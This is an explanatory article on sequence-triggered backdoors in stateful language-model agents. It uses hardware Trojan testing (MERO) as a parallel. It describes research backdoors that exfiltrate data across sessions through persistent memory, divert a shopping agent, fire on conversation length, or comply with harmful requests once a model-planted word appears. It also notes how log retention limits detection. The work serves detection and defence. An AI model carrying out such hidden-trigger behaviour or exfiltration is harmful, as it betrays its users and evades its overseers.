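# Detecting sequence-triggered backdoors in stateful language model agents

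## What makes a backdoor sequence-triggered?

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that someone has trained into a language model and that appears only under a particular condition, called the trigger. The trigger is often a phrase in a single prompt. In a sequence-triggered backdoor, the harmful behaviour appears only after several events have occurred, often in a set order, across several turns of a conversation or several separate sessions. A tester who sends prompts one at a time, each from a clean start, may never see anything wrong.

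Sequence-triggered backdoors have become a practical concern because people now run language models as agents, which use tools and keep notes between sessions. Chip designers faced a similar problem in the 2000s, when companies were sending their designs to outside factories and had to ask whether the chips that came back contained circuitry that wasn't in the design. Their textbook examples are small enough to follow by hand, so it is easier to begin with circuits.

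### Two triggers in a circuit

Each signal in a digital circuit is either 0 or 1 at any given moment. A logic gate computes one signal from others: an AND gate gives 1 only when both of its inputs are 1, and a NOT gate turns 1 into 0 and 0 into 1. A circuit whose gates are wired without loops, called a combinational circuit, stores nothing about past inputs, so the same inputs always give the same output.

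A circuit's memory consists of flip-flops, which hold one bit each. A clock signal alternates between 0 and 1 at a steady rate. Each time the clock rises to 1, every flip-flop takes in a new value and holds it until the next rise, one clock cycle later. A circuit with flip-flops is sequential, meaning its output depends on both its present inputs and what happened in earlier cycles.

A hardware Trojan is a malicious change to a chip design. *MERO*, a 2009 paper by Chakraborty, Wolff and colleagues on exposing Trojans by testing, uses "trigger" for the condition that activates a Trojan and "payload" for the point in the circuit that the Trojan corrupts. (Writers on software and language models mostly use "payload" for the harmful behaviour itself.) The combinational Trojan, one of the paper's two small examples, corrupts an internal signal, S, whenever three others have the values a = 0, b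 = 1 and c = 1 at the same moment. It stores nothing, so what the circuit did a cycle earlier makes no difference.

Their sequential example contains a 3-bit counter, made of three flip-flops that hold a number from 0 to 7. The number goes up by one only if a = 1 and b = 0 when the clock rises. When the count reaches a chosen value, S becomes incorrect. A tester can produce a = 1, b = 0 once, or three times, and still see the chip behave correctly. Chakraborty and colleagues ask for at least eight occurrences, one for each state of the counter, which is enough to pass through every count from any starting value. Hours of ordinary operation can separate these occurrences, as long as nothing resets the counter. An attacker will choose conditions that rarely arise on a test bench but can arise over long use in the field.

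### The counter as a state machine

A finite-state machine describes a system that is always in one of a fixed list of states, begins in a known one, and moves between them according to its inputs. A Mealy machine is a finite-state machine that also produces outputs. Its current state s and current input σ determine both the next state, δ(s, σ), and the output, λ(s, σ).

To draw the counter this way, put eight circles in a row and number them 0 to 7. The machine starts at 0. Its input in each cycle is the pair (a, b). From every circle before the last, an arrow marked (1, 0) leads to the next circle, and a loop marked with the three other pairs leads back to the same circle. Take 7 as the chosen count:

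- δ(s, σ) = s + 1 if σ = (1, 0) and s is below 7, and δ(s, σ) = s for any other input.
- λ(s, σ) is the correct value of S in states 0 to 6, and a wrong value in state 7.

(A real counter would wrap round from 7 to 0, but this doesn't affect how it reaches 7.) The circuit gives correct outputs in all of states 0 to 6, so an observer cannot tell from the outputs how far the count has gone.

The counter needs the same event to occur repeatedly. Chakraborty and colleagues also describe a more general machine in which each step has its own condition, C1 to C8, and the order matters. C2 does nothing if it occurs before C1 has been met. *Stateful Agent Backdoors* (Dai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) includes a program that records three different conditions, in whatever order they occur, as a three-bit string that runs from 000 to 111. That machine also has eight states, but six different orders of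 events lead to the last one. The term "sequence-triggered" covers all three designs. In each, the final event does nothing unless stored state shows that the earlier ones have happened.

### How a fixed model becomes a stateful agent

A language model's behaviour comes from its weights, which are numbers set during training and unchanged by ordinary use. The model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and its context is the text available to it when it produces the next token. Nothing carries over automatically from one request to the next. OpenAI's developer guide *Conversation state* describes each request as "independent and stateless", and the survey *Memory for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the internal activations a model computes are typically gone once it finishes. The model alone therefore resembles the circuit without flip-flops, except that it usually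 samples its output, so the same context fixes the probabilities but not the exact words.

A language model can carry on a conversation because the surrounding software includes earlier turns in each new request. A turn is a message and its reply, and a session is a series of turns that share one growing context. By default, a new session starts afresh, and according to Anthropic's *Using agent memory*, any state the agent built up in the previous session is lost. Persistent memory addresses this by giving the agent a collection of documents outside the model that it can read and write, and that later sessions can reopen.

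An agent reaches that memory, like everything else outside its context, through tool calls. The model writes a structured request, the surrounding application carries it out, and the result comes back as text. Anthropic's *Memory tool* gives an example in which a user asks for help with a customer service ticket. The model requests a listing of its memory directory, receives two file names, and requests one of the files, which contains a rule about addressing customers by their first names. The model's reply follows that rule, so a note from an earlier session has changed the agent's behavior without changing its weights.

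Li, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent Can Defend Itself against Backdoor Attacks*, write this down as a probability distribution. At each step the agent produces a thought T and an action A, and then receives an observation from its environment. In slightly condensed notation, it draws the pair from

π(T, A | I, h; θ)

where I is the user's instruction, h is the history of earlier thoughts, actions and observations, and θ stands for the weights. In their example the instruction is to find every occurrence of "error" in a particular file. The first thought is that the file has to be located, the first action lists a directory, and the listing then becomes part of h. Throughout the task θ is fixed and h grows. A trigger can sit in either of the changing parts, as a keyword in I or as, say, a certain file that turns up in the listing.

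Memory extends the loop across sessions. Let m be the contents of memory when a session begins and x whatever the user and the environment supply during it. The session produces outputs y and an updated memory m′, so it has the form (m, x) → (m′, y). This is the Mealy machine again, with memory in place of the flip-flops. Dai and colleagues represent a backdoored agent this way. The state is a record in persistent memory of how far the attack has progressed, and the input includes which tools are available in the current session. If the necessary tool is missing, the machine stays in its current state, as the counter does on any input except (1, 0).

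Describing an agent as a state machine is mathematically exact up to a point, but the states may be too numerous to list. Schuurmans (2023), in *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, observes that any deterministic language model with inputs of bounded length is equivalent to a finite automaton, and Viriyasuthee (2026), in *Computability of Agentic Systems*, proves the same for a model with a finite context and no randomness in its output. The equivalence holds because a finite vocabulary and a length limit allow only finitely many contexts. With 100,000 possible tokens, though, there are 10^5000 different texts of 1,000 tokens, whereas the counter had eight states. External memory removes the limit on the number of states. Schuurmans attached a read-write memory to an existing model, Flan-U-PaLM 540B, and showed that the combination could simulate a universal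 Turing machine, an idealised computer able to run any program, without any change to the weights.

State can also pass between sessions when nobody has installed a memory system. *Stateless Yet Not Forgetful* (Salem, Paverd and Abdelnabi, 2026) gives the ordinary example of a programmer who has a model write some code and later, in a new session, asks for changes to it. The model's earlier output is now part of its input, along with anything hidden in it. The paper calls this channel "implicit memory" and uses "time bomb" for a backdoor that builds up conditions through it over a series of interactions. A backdoor's carried state, meaning whatever records its progress between events, may therefore be conversation text, a memory entry, a file or an email.

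The circuit has no good parallel for a single conversation, where all the earlier turns are in the context at once. A trigger assembled over five turns is sequential for the agent but combinational for the weights, which process the turns as one long input. A tester who already knew the five turns could present them together in a false transcript. Detection is difficult because the tester does not know them and has far more possible histories to try than possible prompts. By the same reasoning, a trigger with several parts is not sequential if the parts arrive together. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examines a model whose safeguards fail when a prompt sits between two lines from *Romeo and Juliet*. Both lines are required, but they arrive in the same prompt, much as a, b and c take their values in the same clock cycle.

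### Backdoored weights and poisoned memory

An attacker can make an agent misbehave later by hiding the cause in its weights or in its memory, and the two need different defences. *Hidden in Memory* studies attacks through memory, which it calls sleeper memory poisoning. The assistant reads a document, web page or code repository that leads it to store a false memory about its user, and this memory lies dormant until it resurfaces in later conversations. MITRE's *Memory*, an entry in a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, describes the same technique. The model's weights contain no backdoor in these attacks, so deleting the planted text and any copies of it ends the attack.

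Deleting a backdoored model's memory returns the state machine to its starting state, but the rules for moving between states remain in the weights, so the same events can advance it again. The memory entry may also look harmless, since it only has to mark a position that the backdoored weights respond to and a clean model would ignore. Filtering the agent's inputs is difficult for a similar reason. *SilentCall* (2026) plants a single-cue backdoor in tool-using agents and uses an ordinary system date as the trigger, which a filter cannot remove unless its designer already knows the cue.

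Backdoors in model weights became a prominent concern with the 2024 Sleeper Agents study by Hubinger and colleagues. They trained models to produce harmful text on cues such as the stated year, and *SilentCall* recounts that the behaviour persisted through safety training. The year could appear in the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of a conversation, where *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) stresses that it looks entirely benign. An open reconstruction of the setup instead uses a fixed marker at the start of the prompt, which makes an otherwise helpful assistant repeat a hostile phrase. All of these triggers fit into one prompt, and the Sleeper Agents study did not test whether a trigger can be spread over several sessions. Its persistence result also now needs a qualification, because *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*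 (2026) reports that a specialised method, targeted latent adversarial training, improved removal in the models tested without knowledge of the trigger, though ordinary safety fine-tuning remains undependable.

### Who inserts a backdoor, and what the detector holds

Chakraborty and colleagues write that chips can be tampered with in the factory, through outside design software, or through design blocks bought from third parties. The supply chain for models is also vulnerable. Specialised agents are expensive to build, which pushes users towards ready-made ones. Li and colleagues assume an adversary who either trains the agent directly or poisons its fine-tuning data. In the scenario of Dai and colleagues, the attacker fine-tunes a model and publishes it on a public platform, and the victim downloads it. The attacker then gets one piece of text, which Dai and colleagues call the initial trigger,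 in front of the running agent and does nothing further. The final harmful act still depends on later events, so for detection the full trigger is the whole series of events, starting with that text.

Thomas and Francillon's *Backdoors* tries to give a general definition by comparing several state machines for the same system: the one its developer has in mind, the one that actually runs, the one its user expects, and the one an analyst reconstructs. A backdoor is an intentional construct that is present in the developer's machine and the actual one but absent from the user's. Detecting it means reconstructing enough of the actual machine to include the trigger, the payload and the path between them. By that standard, catching an agent in one bad act is only a partial success, since the events that led up to it may still be unknown.

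How much an analyst can reconstruct depends on access. Someone who has downloaded the weights can run the model as often as the budget allows, and can read and alter its internal activations. A customer of a hosted model can only send and receive text, and may not see the model's reasoning. OpenAI's current interface, for example, returns reasoning encrypted by default. An operator may also have logs of what the agent did. Li and colleagues work mainly from such logs and leave the weights alone. They check whether the agent's actions match its stated reasoning, and whether that reasoning matches the user's instruction.

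Logs are more useful for detecting a sequence trigger than a single-prompt trigger, because the early steps may be over long before anyone has a reason to look. Anthropic's memory stores keep a version for every change, and the session's event stream records the agent's reads and writes. But Anthropic may delete old memory versions after 30 days, except for recent versions of entries still in use, and OpenAI by default saves responses for 30 days unless they belong to a stored conversation. If a backdoor advances one step a month, the record of its first step could be gone before the sequence finishes, unless the operator has arranged to keep the logs longer.

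## Which sequence-triggered backdoors have been built in language models?

Since 2024, researchers have built sequence-triggered backdoors that store their state in four main places: the text of a conversation, the length of a conversation, an agent's persistent memory, and program code attached to the model. The location determines what a tester has to inspect and whether a restart clears the state. A backdoor that depends on conversation text loses its state when the session ends, while one that uses persistent memory can resume weeks later.

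Two rates describe how well such a backdoor works. The attack success rate is the share of fully triggered runs in which the payload appears. The false activation rate is the share of runs without the full trigger in which backdoor behaviour appears anyway. An attacker wants an attack success rate near 100% and a false activation rate near zero. Any false activation helps the defender, who can then observe the backdoor without knowing its trigger. Papers define the two rates differently, so a difference of a few percentage points between papers is weak evidence that one backdoor works better than another.

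### Conversation text

The simplest designs split an ordinary trigger into pieces. Tong and colleagues (2024) spread trigger tokens over several user turns, and Yang, Hao and Lin (2025) studied backdoors in multi-turn chat models. Xia, Shang and Zhang review this work in *Interactive Backdoor Attacks in LLM-Based Proactive Dialogue Systems* (2026) and explain that the pieces can also be whole scenarios. In both versions, the model gives the target response only when the history contains every piece.

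In Xia and colleagues' own backdoor, by contrast, the payload, rather than the trigger, is a sequence. One trigger in a user's message activates it, and the harmful guidance can then develop over many replies in a counselling conversation, although the first reply alone may look harmless.

*Chain-of-Trigger* (Qiu, Ma and colleagues, 2025) built a backdoor that needs three cues in order. The agent works in WebShop, a simulated online shop. The first cue is a rare string in the user's instruction, and the other two are pieces of text on pages the agent then reaches. As the cues appear, the agent abandons the user's request and seeks the most expensive item in the shop.

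The test set contained 393 runs. AgentLM-7B and AgentEvol-7B, two models already tuned for this shop, had a success rate of 1.00 at each of the three steps. Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.99, 0.98 and 0.95, and Qwen3-8B scored 1.00, 0.95 and 1.00. If failures at each step were independent, Llama would complete the whole chain about 92% of the time. When one or two cues were missing, the malicious action almost never appeared. The highest rate among these four models was 4%, when AgentLM saw only the third cue. For a fifth model, which works from images of the shop, the success rate at the third step is 1.00 in the paper's summary but 0.75 in its detailed breakdown.

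Qiu and colleagues describe the chain as strictly ordered, but the shop enforces part of that order. The agent normally reaches the page with the second cue by taking the first malicious action, so the second cue is a sign that the first cue has already occurred. The reported tests also remove cues rather than rearrange them, so they show that the backdoor needs all three cues, but not what it would do if all three appeared in the wrong order.

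The backdoored AgentLM also had a higher success score on ordinary shopping tasks, at 0.68, compared with 0.56 for a version trained only on clean examples and 0.38 for the original model. The two general-purpose models showed no such advantage over clean training. A buyer comparing agents by benchmark score could still choose the backdoored one.

In the designs described so far, the cues come from the user or the environment. *The Model Plants the Trigger* (Zhang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) puts the cue in the model's own earlier answer. The user asks a harmless question whose answer tends to include a particular, fairly ordinary word. Once the model has used that word, it complies with a later harmful request instead of refusing. A filter that searches only the user's messages for the cue won't find it.

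Zhang and colleagues tested three backdoored versions each of Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B, Gemma-7B and a model they call DeepSeek-R1. Once the word had appeared, the models complied with the harmful request in 84% to 100% of runs, but the word appeared in only 22% to 65% of the runs meant to produce it. Multiplying the two rates for each version gives an overall success rate of 22% to 64%. Zhang and colleagues say they chose opening questions that would leave enough runs without the word to measure refusals, and that better questions bring the word up almost every time. The higher success figures therefore apply to an attacker who controls the first question. The word is rare in ordinary use, occurring in 2 to 19 of every 10,000 exchanges in the three chat collections that Zhang and colleagues searched.

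After an ordinary first turn, the backdoored models complied with 0% to 4% of harmful requests. After a first turn that was meant to produce the word but didn't, one version of Gemma complied with 17%. The main results don't include matching rates for the original models, so some of this compliance may be ordinary failure to refuse rather than false activation.

### Position and length

A backdoor can also depend on how far a conversation has gone, regardless of what was said. Lu and colleagues, in a 2026 paper on turn-based structural triggers, use the turn number as the cue. For example, a message could activate the payload if it came tenth in a conversation but not if it came first.

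*MetaBackdoor* (Wen, Russinovich and colleagues, 2026) uses length in tokens as the trigger. Transformers, the networks behind most current language models, take in each token's position as well as the token itself, because otherwise they could not distinguish "dog bites man" from "man bites dog". This position information lets the model detect length, so the attacker doesn't need to add suspicious text.

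Wen and colleagues built three kinds of length trigger, which fire at or above a threshold, within a band, or at an exact length. They first tested them on text classification, where the payload is a wrong label. All three kinds succeeded more than 96% of the time on Gemma-3-4B, Qwen3-4B, Phi-4-mini and Olmo-3-7B. The triggers in these tests are not sequential, because a single long input satisfies the condition.

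A length trigger becomes sequential when the length builds up over a conversation. In a second experiment, the payload was a tool call that would email the conversation to an outsider. Below 500 tokens, the call appeared in 1 of 100 trials. Between 500 and 700 tokens it appeared in 17 of 46, and from 700 tokens in 25 of 32, though one of those 25 calls did not contain the right text. The user never typed a trigger. Wen and colleagues call this a proof of concept, which seems fair given that the last group had only 32 trials. A threshold suits a growing conversation better than a band or an exact length, because one long reply could skip over a narrow target.

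Length triggers also take effect gradually around their threshold. One model was supposed to reveal its hidden instructions at 64 tokens or more. It did so in 15% of runs at 60 tokens, but not in every run until 67 tokens. A tester who increases the length gradually might therefore notice the change before reaching the threshold.

The carried state in this case is the distance between token positions, not the number of tokens, and a person reading the transcript would never see it. Wen and colleagues took inputs of 30 to 60 tokens, too short for a backdoor with a threshold of 90, and changed only the position numbers that the model received. Doubling the spacing between positions raised the share of inputs given the attacker's label from 24%, which is how often that label is correct, to 82%. Tripling the spacing raised the share to 100%. Adding the same amount to every position made no difference.

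### Persistent memory

Dai and colleagues built the clearest examples of backdoors that span sessions. Their main program has three active steps. First, when the agent sees the initial trigger, it writes a record to memory. In a later session with access to files, it copies the target data into memory. In a session with network access, it sends the data out. The file and network tools are never available together, so the agent has to wait between steps.

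The test ran over five sessions: start, wait, collect the data, wait again, and send it. Only the memory carried over between sessions. Dai and colleagues counted a run as complete only if the agent performed every step correctly and did nothing that the program forbade. The average success rate was 82.7% for Llama-3.1-8B, 71.7% for Qwen2.5-7B, 88.0% for Qwen2.5-14B and 94.7% for Ministral-3-14B. These rates are two to four percentage points higher if the only requirement is that the data was sent.

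Waiting caused few of the failures. With Llama, every run was on track after the first two sessions, 84.7% were still on track after the session that required collecting the data, and no more were lost in the waiting session that followed. A gap between opportunities therefore makes the attack little less reliable. In practice the gap could be much longer than the single session tested, but nobody has measured how well the record survives weeks of ordinary use.

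Dai and colleagues built three more programs. One can collect the data from either files or email. Another checks whether the collected data are still current and collects them again if not. The third waits until it has detected three conditions, in any order. The table gives the range across the same four models. "Any step" means the agent took some action belonging to the program although nobody had supplied the initial trigger, and "final step" means it attempted the last, harmful action.

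| Program | Sessions | Complete success | False activation, any step | False activation, final step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for each tool | 5 | 71.7–94.7% | 0–7.3% | 0–0.7% |
| Choose between two sources | 5 | 74–99% | 0–12% | 0–3% |
| Go back if the data are out of date | 7 | 26–91% | 0% | 0% |
| Gather three conditions in any order | 3 | 97–100% | 0–2% | 0–2% |

The first row averages three rounds of testing, and the others come from one round each. Each round had 100 runs with the initial trigger and 100 without. Even with no false activations in 100 runs, the true rate could be as high as about 3%.

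Some false activation rates are high enough to help a defender. Ministral performed at least one step of the main program in 7.3% of runs without the trigger. At that rate, a tester who ran 50 ordinary episodes would have about a 98% chance of seeing at least one such step. The tester would still have to recognise it, and a stray memory entry is easy to overlook. Qwen2.5-14B, by contrast, had no false activations in 300 runs.

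Under controlled conditions, the main program also worked in OpenClaw, a publicly available agent system. Both Qwen models completed it in 85% of runs. Without the trigger, they took at least one step of the program in 10% and 3% of runs, respectively, and attempted the final action in 4% and 2%.

The backdoored models had mixed results on general benchmarks. Their scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, changed by less than one point. On shopping tasks, Llama's score fell from 55.3 to 42.4, while the other three models improved. A drop like Llama's might make a buyer suspicious, but only if they had the original model for comparison.

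State can also carry over without a memory system when a model reads back earlier outputs, as in the "time bomb" of Salem and colleagues.

### Added program code

The attacker can also use ordinary software to do the counting. In *Delayed Backdoor Attacks* (Ding, Yang and colleagues, 2026), code attached to the model counts the inputs that contain a trigger, which in the experiments is a pair of rare strings. The model classifies those inputs normally until the count reaches 500, then gives them the attacker's label. This counter is very similar to the one in the hardware example but has a higher threshold.

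Ding and colleagues tested the design on BERT-base, an older language model, which they used only to classify short texts. After the threshold, the attack succeeded on 98.7% to 100% of triggered inputs across four datasets. Before it, the only successes were a few between the 400th and 500th exposures. The paper gives no separate false activation rate for that period. The paper's printed settings do not produce a threshold of 500 under its own formula, so the measured rise at 500 is better evidence of where the threshold lies. By default, reloading the model resets the count to zero, so a model on a server that restarts every night might never reach the threshold.

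*Cancerous Backdoor Attack* (Imu, Nahid and colleagues, 2026) attaches a similar counter to a generative model, but this one counts each trigger word only the first time it appears. The model goes through four stages as the count rises to eight. At one or two, it reasons correctly. At three or four, it leaves out a necessary step but still gives the right answer. At five or six, its reasoning contains an error, although the answer is still right. At seven or eight, both the reasoning and the answer are wrong.

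Imu and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B on three sets of reasoning problems and marked the answers by hand. The models showed the intended behaviour in 70% to 100% of cases in the two middle stages and in 80% to 100% in the last. They describe performance on ordinary requests as consistently high. A tester who reads the reasoning might see a problem at the third word, but one who checks only final answers would notice nothing until the seventh.

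It is debatable whether either of these is a backdoor in the language model, because the weights alone cannot count. In Imu and colleagues' design, however, the weights do contain the four behaviours, and the added code selects among them. Relying on added code helps defenders, because code is much easier to read than weights. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that careful manual inspection may expose their counter.

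### How the structures compare

The designs also differ in which histories activate them. Some triggers allow their events in any order, some require a fixed order, and some depend on how many times an event occurs. Any of these kinds can also allow gaps between events, and whether it does has the largest effect on how often the trigger occurs by chance.

Suppose a trigger needs three particular events, and each session brings one of 100 equally likely events. If the agent remembers what it has seen and accepts the events in any order, the first takes 100/3 sessions on average, the second another 100/2, and the third another 100, for a total of about 183. If the order is fixed but other sessions can come in between, each event takes 100 sessions on average, for a total of 300. If the three events must occur in that order in consecutive sessions, the average is 100³, or one million.

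Requiring a particular order adds fairly little protection against accidental activation, while forbidding gaps adds a great deal. A trigger that allows gaps is more likely to fire when the attacker wants it to, but also more likely to fire during a long test. None of the three triggers will fire in a test unless it preserves the agent's memory between sessions. Real events are not equally likely, and an attacker would choose rare ones.

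Dai and colleagues' main program requires a fixed order but allows gaps. Qiu and colleagues' chain is less tolerant of gaps, because the agent is supposed to back out of the sequence if the next cue is missing. Dai and colleagues also tested a program that accepts its three conditions in any order, using all six possible orders.

Backdoors that count pose a different problem for testers, who must supply enough of whatever is counted. A tester who suspected the right pair of strings could activate Ding and colleagues' backdoor by repeating the pair 500 times. Imu and colleagues' backdoor counts each trigger word only once, so the tester would need several different trigger words, in any order. Length is the easiest quantity to build up, since almost any text adds to it.

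A loop can undo an agent's progress toward the payload. In Dai and colleagues' version, an agent that finds its data out of date discards the data and returns to the collection step. The number of sessions before the payload appears therefore has no fixed limit, and a tester cannot assume that each session brings the agent closer to it.

The tests in the table were not equally demanding, which may partly explain why gathering conditions in any order appears easiest for a model and looping hardest. The loop ran for seven sessions, while the gathering program ran for three and had every necessary tool available throughout. The loop's 26% result is also a poor measure of how hard loops are, because the model tested, Qwen2.5-7B, had already gone wrong in 53% of runs in the first session, before it had to loop back.

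### Limits of the evidence

Most of these experiments used open models with 4 to 14 billion parameters. BERT-base is much smaller, and the name DeepSeek-R1 covers models of very different sizes. None of the papers tested a leading commercial agent. Their results don't suggest that larger models are more resistant to these backdoors. Wen and colleagues found success rates close to 100% for length triggers in Gemma-3 models from 270 million to 12 billion parameters. In Dai and colleagues' tests, moving from the 7-billion to the 14-billion version of Qwen2.5 raised success on the main program from 72% to 88%, and on the loop from 26% to 90%. This may be because larger models are better at following complicated programs, malicious or not.

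The experiments took place in artificial settings. Qiu and colleagues used a simulated shop. In Dai and colleagues' LangChain tests, another language model made up many of the tool responses, and the experimenters chose which tools each session offered. Wen and colleagues checked whether the model wrote a harmful tool call, without assuming that any software would execute it. Zhang and colleagues tested conversations of only two turns, so how long their cue remains effective is unknown.

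Dai and colleagues' backdoor also needs the stored record to enter the prompt of every new session automatically. OpenClaw does this by default, but an agent that looks up only the memories relevant to its current task might never retrieve the record. Other systems summarise or tidy their memories, which could damage the record. Dai and colleagues leave testing the backdoor in such noisy conditions to future work.

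The researchers inserted all these backdoors and knew the full trigger when they measured success. In the cross-session experiments, they also placed the initial trigger directly in the first user request. The success rates therefore apply only after an attacker has persuaded someone to install the model and delivered the trigger to it. They don't measure how often an attacker would manage either step.

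None of these papers reports finding a sequence-triggered backdoor in a deployed model. This is only weak evidence that no deployed model has one. To notice Dai and colleagues' main program from the outside, an operator would have to connect a memory entry in one session, a file read in a second and a network request in a third, each of which could look like part of an ordinary task.

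## How do chip testers activate a hidden Trojan?

Testers can look for a Trojan by applying inputs to a chip and comparing its outputs with those of a trusted design. This approach, called logic testing, succeeds only if one of the inputs activates the trigger and the resulting error reaches an output. Testers don't know which signals the attacker used, so they try to choose a manageable number of inputs that activate as many potential triggers as possible.

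Trying every possible trigger is impractical even for a tiny circuit. The benchmark circuit c880 has only 451 gates, but Chakraborty and colleagues estimate that it has about 10^9 possible four-signal triggers, and about 10^11 possible Trojans counting the choice of which signal to corrupt. Narrowing the search to suspicious signals still leaves too many combinations. *DETERRENT* (Gohil, Patnaik and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a circuit with 150 such signals, which can form about 20 million sets of four.

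### Rare nodes and the MERO method

An attacker can keep a trigger from occurring during tests by building it from signals that seldom take one of their two values, which testers call rare nodes. Normal circuits contain many of them. Jayasena and Mishra (2023) calculate in *Design for Trust Utilizing Rareness Reduction* that an AND gate with two random inputs outputs 1 a quarter of the time. If that output and another random signal feed a second AND gate, the second gate outputs 1 only an eighth of the time.

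In 2009, Chakraborty and colleagues published MERO, a method that aims to make every rare node take its rare value many times. They took the idea from N-detect testing, which manufacturers use to find accidental defects. A simple factory test treats a defect as a signal stuck at 0 or 1, and includes at least one input that would reveal each such fault. Real defects are more varied, and a test set that reveals each fault with N different inputs generally catches more of them. Similarly, if each rare node takes its rare value often enough under varied conditions, the attacker's unknown combination will probably occur.

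The procedure starts from the trusted design and has six steps:

1. Simulate the design on 100,000 random inputs, and record how often each signal is 0 and how often it is 1.
2. List the rare nodes. In the main experiments, these are the signals whose less common value appears at most 20% of the time.
3. For each random input, count how many rare nodes take their rare values. Sort the inputs from the highest count to the lowest.
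4. Go through the inputs in that order, flipping one bit at a time. Keep a flip if it raises the count, ignoring any rare node that has already reached N.
5. Add the altered input to the test set if it brings at least one rare node closer to N.
6. Stop when every rare node has taken its rare value N times, or when the random inputs run out.

A five-input circuit from Lyu and Mishra (2021), in *Scalable Activation of Rare Triggers in Hardware Trojans*, is small enough to show how the bit-flipping works. Call the inputs x1 to x5. The circuit has four signals of interest, each of which takes its rare value on a quarter of all inputs:

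- A does so when x1 = 0 and x4 = 0.
- B does so when x2 = 1 and x3 = 0.
- C does so when x3 = 0 and x4 = 0.
- D does so when x3 and x4 differ and x5 = 0.

The input 11000 gives B and C their rare values. Flipping its first bit produces 01000, which also gives A its rare value, so MERO keeps the flip. The input 11010 gives B and D their rare values, and no single flip raises that count, so the search stops at two rare values. The input 01000, which produces three, is two flips away. In their conference slides, Chakraborty and colleagues also allow two bits to change at once, which would find 01000.

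### The formula behind the repetition

Suppose a trigger uses q rare nodes, whose rare values have probabilities p1, p2 and so on up to pq. If a tester applies T random inputs, the first node takes its rare value about T × p1 times. The tester wants this number to be at least N, so write it as cN, where c is 1 or more and allows for any excess. The trigger requires all q rare values at the same moment. If the nodes are independent, this happens with probability p1 × p2 × … × pq, and the expected number of activations is

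S = T · p1 · p2 ⋯ pq = c · N · p2 · p3 ⋯ pq

The formula omits p1 because N already counts the first node's rare values. Doubling N doubles S, while each extra node multiplies S by another small probability. With N = 1,000, c = 1 and every probability at 0.2, the tests should activate a two-signal trigger about 200 times and a four-signal trigger about 8 times. For an eight-signal trigger, S is only 0.013, so the tests will probably not activate it.

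Chakraborty and colleagues aim for S to be at least 1. But S is the average number of activations, and if activations occur independently, an average of 1 still leaves about a 37% chance that none occurs.

The assumption that the nodes are independent can also be badly wrong. In the five-input circuit, A, B and C take their rare values together on one input in 16 because their conditions overlap, but the assumption gives an estimate of one in 64. It also gives one in 64 for A, B and D, which can never take their rare values together because A needs x4 = 0 and B needs x3 = 0, while D needs x3 and x4 to differ. MERO also selects and alters its inputs, so they are no longer random draws. The formula is therefore more useful for predicting whether coverage will rise or fall than for estimating the coverage of a particular circuit. In the simulations, coverage did rise with N, though it levelled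 off at around N = 200, and it fell as triggers used more signals.

### How well MERO worked

Chakraborty and colleagues tested MERO on eight benchmark circuits with N = 1,000. Its test sets averaged 14,534 inputs, about 85% fewer than the 100,000 random inputs in the comparison. They measured trigger coverage, the share of sampled possible Trojans whose trigger a test set activates. For two-signal triggers, average coverage was 99.4% with MERO and 98.8% with random inputs. For four-signal triggers, the averages were 93.5% and 88.7%. Standard factory tests for stuck signals activated only 19.7% of the four-signal triggers, so a chip that passes them could easily contain a Trojan.

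MERO did not outperform the much larger set of random tests on every circuit. On c6288, it activated 92.5% of four-signal triggers, compared with 99.9% for the random set. An activated Trojan can also go undetected, because the error it causes may disappear before it reaches a point the tester can observe. On average, MERO's tests detected 82.8% of the four-signal Trojans.

Generating and evaluating a test set took about 13.5 hours per circuit on a 2009 workstation. A manufacturer does this only once per design, and the shorter test set saves time on every chip.

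### Triggers with memory

The same paper reports a smaller experiment on sequential Trojans. Chakraborty and colleagues built counters with 2 to 32 states that advanced when a two-signal condition occurred. The table gives the trigger coverage, in per cent, for the benchmark circuit s15850. A Trojan with zero states is combinational.

| Tests | 0 states | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
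| 100,000 random inputs | 94.2 | 92.0 | 86.8 | 76.6 | 61.1 | 48.6 |
| MERO | 95.9 | 95.3 | 94.0 | 91.9 | 87.7 | 79.8 |

The formula helps explain the decline. A condition that occurs five times during testing activates a combinational Trojan but leaves a 32-state counter far from its last state. MERO produces rare conditions more often and kept most of its coverage with about a third as many inputs.

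The advantage comes almost entirely from this circuit. On s35932, both methods activated every sampled trigger at every size. On s13207, random inputs did slightly better against the 32-state counter, with 98.4% coverage compared with 97.9%.

One of the two assumptions behind these results is that testers have scan access, which lets them read and write the chip's stored state directly. They can then set up an internal condition without running the chip through the events that normally lead to it.

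The other is that the Trojan's state machine has no loops that return it to an earlier state, so the counter can wait or advance but never loses progress. Chakraborty and colleagues expect similar coverage for a machine that needs eight different conditions in order, provided each is as rare as the counter's single condition. This is reasonable for random inputs, since the average wait is the same. But they tested only counters, which aren't affected by the order of the tests. An ordered trigger will never get past its first step if every test that produces the second condition comes before any test that produces the first. For machines that can return to an earlier state, they say that coverage may change and that testers could adjust N, but they report no experiment.

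### Three events and three waiting times

The trigger in the earlier example needs three different events in a fixed order. Each has a 1% chance of occurring on any turn of a conversation, and at most one can occur per turn. The average wait is 300 turns if progress persists through any gap between events, and one million if the events must occur on consecutive turns. Many agents fall between these extremes because they keep their progress only until the session ends.

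If the agent loses its progress after each 20-turn session, all three events must occur within one session. On every turn, there is a 1% chance of the event that the trigger needs next, so the session must contain at least three successes in 20 tries. The probability is

1 − 0.99²⁰ − 20(0.01)(0.99¹⁹) − 190(0.01²)(0.99¹⁸) ≈ 0.001

About one session in 1,000 therefore completes the chain, for an average wait of about 20,000 turns.

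| What happens to progress | Average wait, 1% events | Chance of activation in 10,000 turns | Average wait, 10% events |
|---|---|---|---|
| It persists | 300 turns | almost 100% | 30 turns |
| It is lost after 20 turns | about 20,000 turns | about 39% | about 60 turns |
| Any gap erases it | 1,000,000 turns | about 1% | 1,000 turns |

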